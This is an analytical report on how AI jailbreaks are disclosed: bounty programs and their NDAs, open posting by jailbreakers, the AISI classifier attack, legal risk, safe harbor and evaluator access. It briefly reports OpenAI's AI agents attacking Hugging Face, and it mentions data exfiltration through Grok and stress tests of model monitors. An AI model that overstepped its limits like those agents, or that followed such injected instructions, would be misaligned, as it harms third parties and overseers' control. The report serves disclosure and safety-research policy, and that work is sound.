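OpenAI was slower to pay for jailbreaks. When it opened a bounty for security flaws in 2023, it asked people to report safety problems in its models through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

OpenAI made an exception for biology and chemistry in July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) announced an August round for GPT-5 with the same prizes.

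The next round opened in April 2026 and covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five but added a requirement that the attack not trigger moderation. It no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts. In the system card, the model's safety document, OpenAI called this a "public" bounty for "selected" researchers (quoted by thezvi in *GPT 5.5*).

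On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional rounds into a permanent private program that people can apply to at any time, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Since July 27 the program has covered GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes. The company announced no results from the three earlier rounds, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether it raised the reward because nobody had won it.

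| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | People with relevant experience, by application or invitation | People selected from applications; those who applied for the GPT-5.5 round need not apply again |
| What counts as universal | One strategy that gets detailed answers to all the set questions | One prompt that answers every question from a new chat |
| Who grades | Anthropic, with an automated comparison to an unprotected model | OpenAI, by a standard that outsiders cannot see |
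| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Partial success | Payment rises with the number of questions answered | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| What finders can say | Nothing about a jailbreak without consent, even after a repair | An NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |

OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak more narrowly than Anthropic does, as a single prompt that works on every question. An attacker who has to adjust a prompt slightly for each question might meet Anthropic's definition but would not qualify for OpenAI's top prize. A real attacker could easily make such adjustments, so Anthropic's definition fits the threat better, though OpenAI's is simple to check.

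### What other programs leave out

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the bounties of seven developers. Only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, although OpenAI opened its first that July. Google's program excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. The institute found no program at xAI (now SpaceXAI) or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu.

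A year later little had changed, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their bounties. SpaceXAI had a bounty by then but directed reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

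Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports of jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found no way to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgment. Google says it offers no bounty because repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

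Anthropic's experience partly supports Google, since Anthropic was still redesigning its classifiers months after the public test. But it also weakens Google's conclusion, because a report can be useful even if the repair is slow, and can help a company decide which repairs to make first.

OpenAI takes a similar position outside biology. In March 2026, it announced a public bounty for safety problems, mostly those in which an AI agent harms its user or leaks information (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who find them to its private rounds. The top reward is $7,500, according to DIGIT.

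This public bounty has paid little so far. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the spring or early summer of 2026, counted six rewards in total and an average reward of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. The author thought this was most likely because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but could not rule out that OpenAI was rejecting valid reports to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why.

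OpenAI's top reward for an ordinary security flaw is more than three times its top jailbreak reward. In November 2026 it raised most of its rewards and added bonuses for clear reports and regular contributors, so an exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). But the basic reward for a critical flaw in a product such as ChatGPT normally stops at $30,000, and only exceptional findings qualify for up to $100,000 before bonuses. A universal biology jailbreak can therefore earn more than most critical security flaws.

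Engineers can usually fix a security hole for good once someone reliably demonstrates it, while a jailbreak report may lead only to a partial repair. That could justify paying less per jailbreak report, but it doesn't make the problem a low priority, since a universal jailbreak could contribute to mass casualties. Google's highest reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, according to the forum post, and it pays nothing for a jailbreak.

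Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade for risk assessment, a C+. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The institute's description of a C+ includes "little external input." The category covers much more than bounties, so Google may have made up for its lack of one elsewhere. Still, the grades suggest that the institute's outside experts did not think paying for jailbreaks under an NDA gave Anthropic or OpenAI a clear lead over Google.

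### The dispute over the terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that companies need secrecy while they fix a jailbreak, but object that the NDAs have no end date. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent." Under OpenAI's rules, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Either company can agree to publication, but participants have no set date after which they can publish, whereas Project Zero's researchers do. OpenAI's wording also appears to cover its own replies, so participants who think OpenAI wrongly rejected their reports probably cannot publish the correspondence.

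Companies have also used NDAs in ordinary bug bounties, and security researchers have criticized them there too. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them," perhaps for no money (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

The terms probably keep some skilled people away. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most reactions to the GPT-5.5 round were critical. One commenter interested in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." These few comments don't establish how many people stay away, and Anthropic's first round attracted plenty of applicants. But a bounty depends on finding a few exceptional attackers, so losing even a small number of them could matter.

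People who decline the NDA have few other ways to report a dangerous jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these people have nowhere safe to send one that concerns CBRN weapons. That may be slightly too strong for Anthropic, which gave an email address for safety problems in 2024 and added a form in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks found on public websites. Anthropic did not promise to pay for reports sent through the form.

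The second main complaint is about grading, because developers have a reason to set a high bar for success. Cunningham and colleagues at one point describe universal jailbreaks as those that work on "a majority of target queries." The one serious attack on Anthropic's production version fits that description, because it got passing answers to six or seven of the eight questions. In their summary, however, they emphasize that no attack answered all eight. They published the details, so readers can judge for themselves. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its biology rounds.

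Participants also cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic offered them one resubmission to improve an attack, but judged that itself too. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had a better arrangement, with staff of Britain's AISI deciding disputed cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals, and that companies publish how often their leaders overrule the expert.

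The case that bounties pay too little is more mixed. Rewards of $35,000 and $50,000 are substantial, but few people can expect to win them. In its first three rounds, OpenAI promised the top prize only to the first finder, so someone who found a different universal jailbreak a week later would have had to rely on the company's discretion. The NDA would still have covered that person's findings.

The NDAs may do the most harm by restricting what finders can tell other companies. A universal jailbreak often works on several developers' models, but the NDAs do not clearly permit a finder who reports one to a developer to warn the others. The developer that received the report could pass on the warning through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but only to other members, and the finder could not check whether it had.

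### How far the labs' reasons go

The companies' strongest reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic has also argued that without well-paid, legitimate channels, some finders might sell jailbreaks on the black market. This is a good reason to pay finders, but it has little bearing on what they may say after the flaw is fixed. In its announcements, OpenAI lists the NDA as a condition of entry without explaining why.

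The danger of misuse fully justifies keeping the successful prompts and the model's answers secret, probably permanently. A prompt may still work on another company's model, and dangerous instructions remain dangerous after a repair. The risk also justifies keeping the method secret until the developer has had time to respond, which for biological weapons could reasonably take longer than Project Zero's 90 days. Even a summary needs care, because a company may be unsure that a repair is complete and AI agents can now rebuild some attacks from a written description.

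But the same danger does not justify a permanent ban on revealing that a jailbreak existed, roughly how serious it was, when the finder reported it and how long the fix took. Those facts don't help an attacker much once the jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic has published similar information, including general descriptions of successful attacks. It also runs an unpaid program for cyberattack jailbreaks that requires no NDA and lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. Biological information is more dangerous, which justifies withholding more of the details but not the whole finding.

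OpenAI has also allowed this kind of publication, under a different arrangement. SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological threats, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers turned off and found that it rarely refused one type of dangerous request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every time. SecureBio published the finding in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* on December 2, 2026, about two weeks after the model's release. The finding was less embarrassing for OpenAI than a successful bounty report would be, because the model with all its safeguards had refused the requests throughout. But the case shows that a company can let an outsider describe a repaired weakness in a biology safeguard without releasing the prompts.

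Secrecy about grading is partly justified. Anthropic's grading lists contain the key facts of a dangerous answer, so publishing the current ones could help a weapon maker, and participants could write answers to match them. A company could still publish its pass mark, procedure and totals, as Anthropic did for its early rounds. These risks also don't explain the lack of an outside appeal, since the company could give a trusted expert access to the lists under an NDA.

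The reasons for secrecy are weakest when the finder wants to warn another affected developer. A short private report to that developer's safety team does increase the chance of a leak, but this risk is small compared with leaving the developer's users exposed until somebody warns it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers only full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was repaired or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then. They would also like an independent clearing house to handle reports in the longer run, but the companies could change their NDAs without one. The main harm to the companies would be to their reputations, because finders could tell the public how long a repair took.

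## Independent jailbreakers, legal risk and open posting

Independent researchers who have not signed an NDA can publish a jailbreak whenever they like. But they usually have no lawyer and no contact at the company they want to warn. Some post their findings on social media, others try to report them privately, and others sell them to a third party.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator is an anonymous jailbreaker known for breaking new models soon after their release and announcing it on X. In August 2025, about a day after OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models, Pliny posted that they were jailbroken and listed a nerve agent and malware among the subjects the models had discussed. OpenAI had just opened a Kaggle contest for finding flaws in one of those models, and Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) contrasted the public post with a private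 submission. The contest required teams to publish their findings, so a nondisclosure agreement does not explain Pliny's choice to post publicly.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that passed sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Shortly afterward, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. The posted examples concerned cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that they did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

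Outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute, because they could not easily tell from a posted answer which of the two models had written it or whether it would have helped anyone do harm. A bounty report is at least graded against fixed questions, even if the company does the grading.

The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, Mozilla's bug bounty program, 0DIN, blames Pliny's post for the order. But in *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, which dealt with the government directly, attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers.

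In July 2026 Pliny instead announced a universal jailbreak technique but withheld it for a disclosure period, saying this was partly because of worry about more model bans. The government had by then lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, but OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Pliny therefore had reason to think that a public jailbreak could lead to ordinary users losing access to a model. It is unclear which companies Pliny told, whether they fixed the flaw, or whether the disclosure period has ended.

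### The report that xAI did not answer

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, found a universal jailbreak by accident in September 2025. Barton-Cooper was producing examples of misbehaving AI agents to train software to detect such behavior, and realized that the same material could be used against a model's safeguards. Adapting the material took two or three hours. After about three days of further tests, the jailbreak had worked on three of the four leading models.

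Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the original code but began contacting the affected companies instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the October report to xAI (now SpaceXAI) included screenshots of several dangerous answers, with the most sensitive parts of the chemical weapon instructions blacked out, and received only an automated reply.

xAI may have acted on the report even though it did not reply. When Barton-Cooper tested newer Grok models in 2026, they resisted this jailbreak much better than the 2025 versions had. SpaceXAI has not confirmed whether it improved its safeguards because of the report or for other reasons. Without a reply, Barton-Cooper could not know whether anyone was working on a fix or when it would be safe to publish.

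In 2026 Barton-Cooper published results from testing the jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, but did not publish the prompt. Anthropic's newest models gave no fully harmful answers, while several open-weight models almost always gave them. Some developers had fixed the problem by then, and others had released new models that were still vulnerable. A biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the answers and judged that they were sometimes incomplete or wrong but gave extensive detail on especially dangerous subjects.

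Barton-Cooper gave three main reasons for publishing: the attack combined methods that other researchers had already described, the results would help developers and inform the public, and the prompt would stay private. Affected labs and government safety institutes could ask for a fuller version. Barton-Cooper also recognized that naming the most vulnerable models might direct attackers to them.

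The public version leaves out how the parts of the attack fit together, which should make the attack harder for an AI agent to rebuild. Because of this omission, most readers also have to trust the results.

Barton-Cooper waited much longer than Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline, but no agreement had set the date. One person had to weigh the interests of seven developers and the public, and decide how much detail was safe to publish.

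### What independents earn

An independent jailbreaker who wants to be paid can apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty program and sign the NDA, or sell a report to 0DIN. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN in 2024. 0DIN buys reports about any developer's widely used models, even if the developer does not pay for jailbreaks itself.

A finder can first send 0DIN a short summary without the full method. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. The finder can then decide whether to hand over the details, which 0DIN tries to confirm within two weeks. This helps protect finders from giving away a discovery for nothing, although payment remains at 0DIN's discretion.

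0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards from $500 to $15,000, with $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and the maximum for extracting a model's parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI offer many times more for a universal jailbreak. 0DIN's reward may be reasonable for a jailbreak that took an afternoon, but it is low for one that took weeks.

Finders can stay anonymous to the public, but 0DIN requires government identification before it pays them. Someone like Pliny would have to trust Mozilla with a real name. People in countries under US sanctions cannot take part, and neither can anyone who has a business relationship with the affected developer, which could exclude a freelancer who also does red teaming for that developer.

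Pliny's income is poorly documented. A blog post, *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, mentions a grant from the investor Marc Andreessen and short red-teaming contracts, but it is a weak source and gives little detail about the amounts. If the post is right, open posting may pay indirectly by attracting donors and clients. Barton-Cooper received a salary from MATS but nothing from xAI for the report.

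### What 0DIN does with the reports

After 0DIN and the finder agree on terms, 0DIN sends the affected company an overview and offers the full report. It writes to the company's published security contact if it can find one, and otherwise tries general addresses. This saves the finder from having to contact several companies, but a company that ignores messages to its own safety address may ignore 0DIN too.

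0DIN's timetable for publication depends on the kind of flaw. For a flaw in an application built on a model, the company has up to 120 days before publication. If the company doesn't answer three attempts to contact it in two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. A flaw in the model itself has no deadline. 0DIN publishes it after deciding, "in our sole discretion," that it no longer matters much for mainstream models.

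The lack of a deadline makes sense for a method that still works on several companies' models. But a developer that never repairs the flaw can delay publication indefinitely, and the finder has to keep quiet in the meantime. 0DIN (2026) lists one low-severity entry about Grok as disclosed on July 21, 2025 and published on July 10, 2026, almost a year later.

According to 0DIN, its published entries list the affected models, classify the attack and include signatures that help defenders recognize it. 0DIN also offers a feed of new threats and a hosted scanner for testing models, whose tests it says come partly from bug bounty reports. Defenders can therefore use a finding while its details are still private. 0DIN has a commercial interest in collecting attacks, which may help explain why it buys reports of flaws in other companies' products.

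0DIN's catalog also gives a rough measure of progress in safeguards. 0DIN found that 130 of its known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing, so 0DIN calls 11 a minimum. These figures come from a company that sells testing, and they cover only attacks it already had. Still, they suggest that many old jailbreaks stop working when a developer improves its safeguards, but some still work.

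### What the law forbids

A jailbreaker's most immediate legal problem is the contract with the AI company. Trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the company's usage policy, so the company can close the jailbreaker's account. The image company Midjourney closed the account of the artist Reid Southen, who had been publishing evidence that its model reproduced copyrighted film scenes. Losing an account also prevents a jailbreaker from checking whether a fix works.

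The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who sends prompts from an ordinary account is therefore unlikely to commit a federal crime just by breaking the provider's usage policy.

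The legal risk is greater after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A jailbreaker who opens a new account after being banned could face a similar argument.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also defines the research in terms of security flaws. A jailbreak may not count as one, so a jailbreaker cannot be sure the policy applies.

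Copyright law creates a different uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Researchers and companies, including HackerOne, asked for another to cover research on bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI.

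The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption from section 1201 in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their online services, such as their power to close accounts. An exemption would not have changed that. The decision left researchers without the assurance they had wanted, though it did not declare jailbreaking illegal. The next round of petitions was open until August 24, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on security research law.

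*Policy Pulse* reports that a proposed legal defense under the Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers in Britain.

### Safe harbor

Companies can reduce these risks with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and others, asked AI companies for both protections, and more than 100 researchers supported the idea in an open letter.

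The first was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. The second was a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The authors included it because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

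OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its legal promise to some research on model vulnerabilities and safety, though the authors thought the wording was still unclear. Many companies already had safe-harbor terms for ordinary security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these may not protect jailbreakers, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from the programs that these terms normally cover.

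HackerOne introduced standard terms for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting parts of its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party objects. These terms cover more of the legal risk than older ones, but they apply only to systems the adopting company owns or controls.

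| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges under the computer-misuse law for good-faith security research | Lawsuits, state charges and possibly research on harmful answers |
| Safe-harbor proposal, 2024 | Lawsuits and account bans | Any company that has not agreed to it |
| Companies' ordinary security terms | Research within the scope of the program | Jailbreaks, at several large developers |
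| HackerOne's AI terms, 2026 | Legal action and conflicting terms of service | Companies that have not adopted the terms, and other companies' models |

Someone who tests a universal jailbreak on five companies' models needs permission from all five, and one refusal creates a legal risk. A company also cannot waive criminal laws that apply to what its model produces. In the United States, for example, a researcher who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may break the law by possessing it, even with the developer's permission.

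A safe harbor does not require a company to reply or fix anything. Anthropic's unpaid program for cyberattack jailbreaks, which requires no NDA, comes closer to what independent jailbreakers need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the program also explicitly allows them to warn other affected developers. But it does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

### Is it better to post openly?

People who post jailbreaks openly can argue that publicity makes companies act. The best examples come from SpaceXAI, although they involve prompt injection. In 2024 a researcher reported several ways attackers could manipulate Grok or use it to leak information. xAI asked questions for weeks, then closed every report as "Informational," so the researcher published them, according to Willison (2024). In August 2026, another team published a way to steal users' data through Grok. The company had known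 since June, but the attack still worked when the article appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

In both cases private reporting had not led to a timely fix, and users had a strong interest in knowing about the flaw because they could stop giving Grok access to private information. This argument for publishing is weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, because the likely victims do not use the model and cannot protect themselves by reading about the flaw.

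There is little evidence that posting a jailbreak leads to a lasting fix. OpenAI seems to have blocked the popular handwritten prompt that Chao and colleagues tried. But in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, from some years ago, Pliny said they knew of no company that had fully fixed any of their jailbreaks. Pliny has an interest in that answer, but it fits the wider pattern of companies blocking a known prompt more easily than the method behind it.

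Open posting has probably done more for public knowledge than testing under NDAs. Pliny has repeatedly reminded people in public posts that a new model's safeguards may fail within hours, sometimes while the developer was advertising how well it had tested them. Companies that require NDAs have published much less about their failures. Without open posting, the public would depend heavily on the companies' own accounts.

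The risk is that someone uses the jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The reports show that dangerous people are looking for jailbreak prompts, though not that either group used one from a researcher's post. A working prompt needs no further development. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that early release of attack code did not make software companies fix flaws faster, and there is no obvious reason to expect a better result with jailbreaks.

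Researchers can get most of the public benefit without taking this risk. In July 2026 the AI security company Mindgard told a journalist that a jailbreak of ChatGPT's image safeguards also worked on Grok. The journalist reviewed the prompt and reported that it produced sexual and violent images (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). CERT/CC has published a notice about two jailbreaks that affected services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In both cases, readers learned which companies' safeguards had failed and didn't have to rely only on the finder's word.

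That last point answers the best argument for posting the full prompt, which is that companies can dismiss a claim nobody else can test. Pliny's dispute with Anthropic shows that posting examples may not settle a disagreement. A trusted reviewer with access to the prompt and the complete answers would probably have done more to settle that one.

The case against posting a jailbreak prompt is therefore strong if it could help cause mass casualties, even if the company never replies. The finder can still publish a general account after a reasonable wait, as Barton-Cooper did. The case against posting is much weaker if the jailbreak produces only insults or information from an ordinary textbook, because early publication can embarrass the developer but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Many jailbreaks fall between the two, and the finder may not have the expertise to judge how dangerous the answers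 are.

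## Government and nonprofit testers

Government institutes and established nonprofits can usually get an answer from an AI company, which independent jailbreakers often cannot. But these institutes and nonprofits tend to depend on the company for other things, such as keeping their accounts open or giving them access to an unreleased model. Some publish after giving the company a few weeks' notice, and others sign contracts that let the company remove evidence from their reports.

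### Six weeks' notice

Britain's AISI published its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers in February 2026. The attack had worked on the versions in use in November 2025. Davies and colleagues told both companies at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced the attack with the institute. The companies were still working on defenses when the paper came out.

The researchers published before a finished fix existed because they did not expect one. They argue that the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it. They wanted other developers to know that companies also need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. They also thought capable attackers were probably already trying similar ideas. Zou and colleagues said much the same about their attack in 2023, and outsiders still have no good way to check this claim.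 But the decision to publish depended less on this claim this time, because AISI released much less.

The paper explains the central idea and reports how well the attack worked, but leaves out the code, the successful prompts and the refinements that made the method efficient and stable. It also leaves out a handwritten jailbreak that the researchers needed to get past the model's own training. The automated method dealt only with the classifiers, so someone who rebuilt it would still have an incomplete attack.

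Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. A bounty participant who found the same attack would have needed Anthropic's consent to disclose it. AISI named both companies and the affected models, and published the success rates. Anthropic helped with the research, so it evidently could accept publication of a serious attack when the authors left out the details that made it work.

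### Watching engineers try to rebuild the attack

Researchers who withhold code usually have to guess how much protection this gives, but AISI tested it. Davies and colleagues watched experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public version of the paper and concluded that anyone doing so would need substantial further research and development.

This check matters more now that AI agents can rebuild many attacks from a paper. If the engineers had quickly produced a working attack, the researchers would have known before publication that they had to cut more.

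Difficulty in rebuilding the attack is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that those engineers found the job hard with the time and tools they had. The impact statement omits how many engineers took part, how long they worked, how far they got and whether they used AI agents. A more patient attacker might succeed, or an ordinary one with next year's programming tools might, and the researchers could not then take back the paper.

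The check also provides little evidence about whether the paper could help someone use the same idea to develop a different attack. Other researchers could still adopt the check with little effort, and it would be more informative if they reported the hours spent and included a strong AI agent among the testers. They could repeat it when better agents appear. It would be too late to withhold anything by then, but a successful attempt would warn developers that they had less time than they thought.

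Governments have not settled how much testers should reveal. Participants in a discussion summarized by the AI Security Institute (AISI) called it an open question, because openness about methods can make dangerous results easier to reproduce. Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators document their methods but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. AISI's paper roughly follows that advice. The advice does not specify which details are dangerous, and AISI's experiment was an attempt to find out.

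### FAR.AI and the developers

FAR.AI tests models for governments as well as developers. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describe an "uneven" experience of getting jailbreaks fixed, even though Gleave knows people at several AI companies, which should make it easier for FAR.AI than for most. Developers dispute how serious findings are, set their own timetables, and do not guarantee that they will act on a particular report.

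In the two authors' experience, someone had to personally contact staff on the relevant teams to draw attention to a finding. This arrangement can stop working when one employee changes jobs.

Disputes over severity are partly reasonable. The developer may know about another safeguard that would have stopped a real attacker, or may think that the answers contain errors. But a low rating also lets the developer put off an expensive repair, which is more tempting when there are many findings. One of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. A company could block each reported example and declare the problem fixed, even though so many examples suggest that the safeguard itself is weak.

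AISI seems to have been better received, since both companies reproduced its attack and began work on defenses. The comparison is loose because Gleave was summarizing work with many developers, while AISI was describing a single case. AISI is also a government body, and the companies knew it was about to publish. A tester cannot apply that pressure if its contract lets the developer decide on publication.

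### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies the behavior of AI models, divides flaws into two categories in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026.

| | Security vulnerabilities | Behavioral flaws |
|---|---|---|
| What the category covers | Ordinary computer security flaws and the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks | Most other problems with behavior and safeguards, such as manipulation, deception, hate speech and the grooming of children |
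| Notice to the developer | Generally before publication | Transluce decides case by case |
| Time before publication | Generally no more than 60 days after notice, if the system is publicly available | No set period |

Transluce will extend its 60-day limit only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The limit is shorter than Project Zero's current 90 days and a little longer than the minimum notice AISI gave. Transluce can also warn other companies whose systems the vulnerability may affect, which the bounties' NDAs do not clearly permit.

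For behavioral flaws, Transluce asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect people in the meantime. If a chatbot encourages delusions in people who are mentally ill, for example, there is a good case for publishing at once, because criminals gain little from the information and families can use it to choose another product.

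The boundary between the categories is unclear. Transluce defines a security vulnerability partly by the existence of a specific, feasible fix, yet it lists universal jailbreaks as an example. AISI's attack was universal, but AISI said no single patch could stop it. Transluce would probably still warn the developer, since the attack concerned biological weapons. Under a strict reading of the definition, however, developers would get no advance notice of the flaws that are hardest to fix.

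The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make CBRN weapons. It is especially cautious about open-weight models, which nobody can reliably patch.
- It may keep some attack prompts from the developer, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the problem or only blocked the reported examples.
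- It may give no notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- An NDA or other contract may prevent it from following the policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to offer a safe harbor, because those that refuse may first learn of a flaw from the news. The exception for contracts could weaken the whole policy, because Transluce's deadline is firm when it tests a public product from outside, but a contract can remove it when Transluce accepts privileged access.

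Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. As Transluce describes it, the requirement sets no particular deadline, so two organizations could both comply and treat the same jailbreak differently. Still, developers and the public would know in advance what each organization intended to do. Researchers who follow no published policy often decide how to disclose a vulnerability only after they have found it.

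### From written approval to embedded assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI gave outside testers few rights to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organizations that tested models before release. These organizations needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI checked drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidential information, which gave it more room to dispute findings. The contracts treated their own terms and the answers of unreleased models as confidential.

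OpenAI offered all these testers compensation, and some declined it. OpenAI said that payment never depended on the results. Several organizations published reports under this system, including METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test advanced models. But readers could not know whether OpenAI had turned down other reports.

Pressure to give outside evaluators deeper access grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It said outsiders would have to work inside the companies while the models were still in training. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like" access.

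Most of the resulting work concerns models that misbehave on their own rather than people who jailbreak them, but some of it is close to attack research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, and that the two have preliminarily agreed to another such test. An embedded assessor who finds a weak safeguard would also have to follow these contracts when deciding what to publish.

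### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had employee-like access. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

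In its first report under this arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze data. The work ended on October 29 and the report came out on November 5, so Anthropic's review can't have delayed it much.

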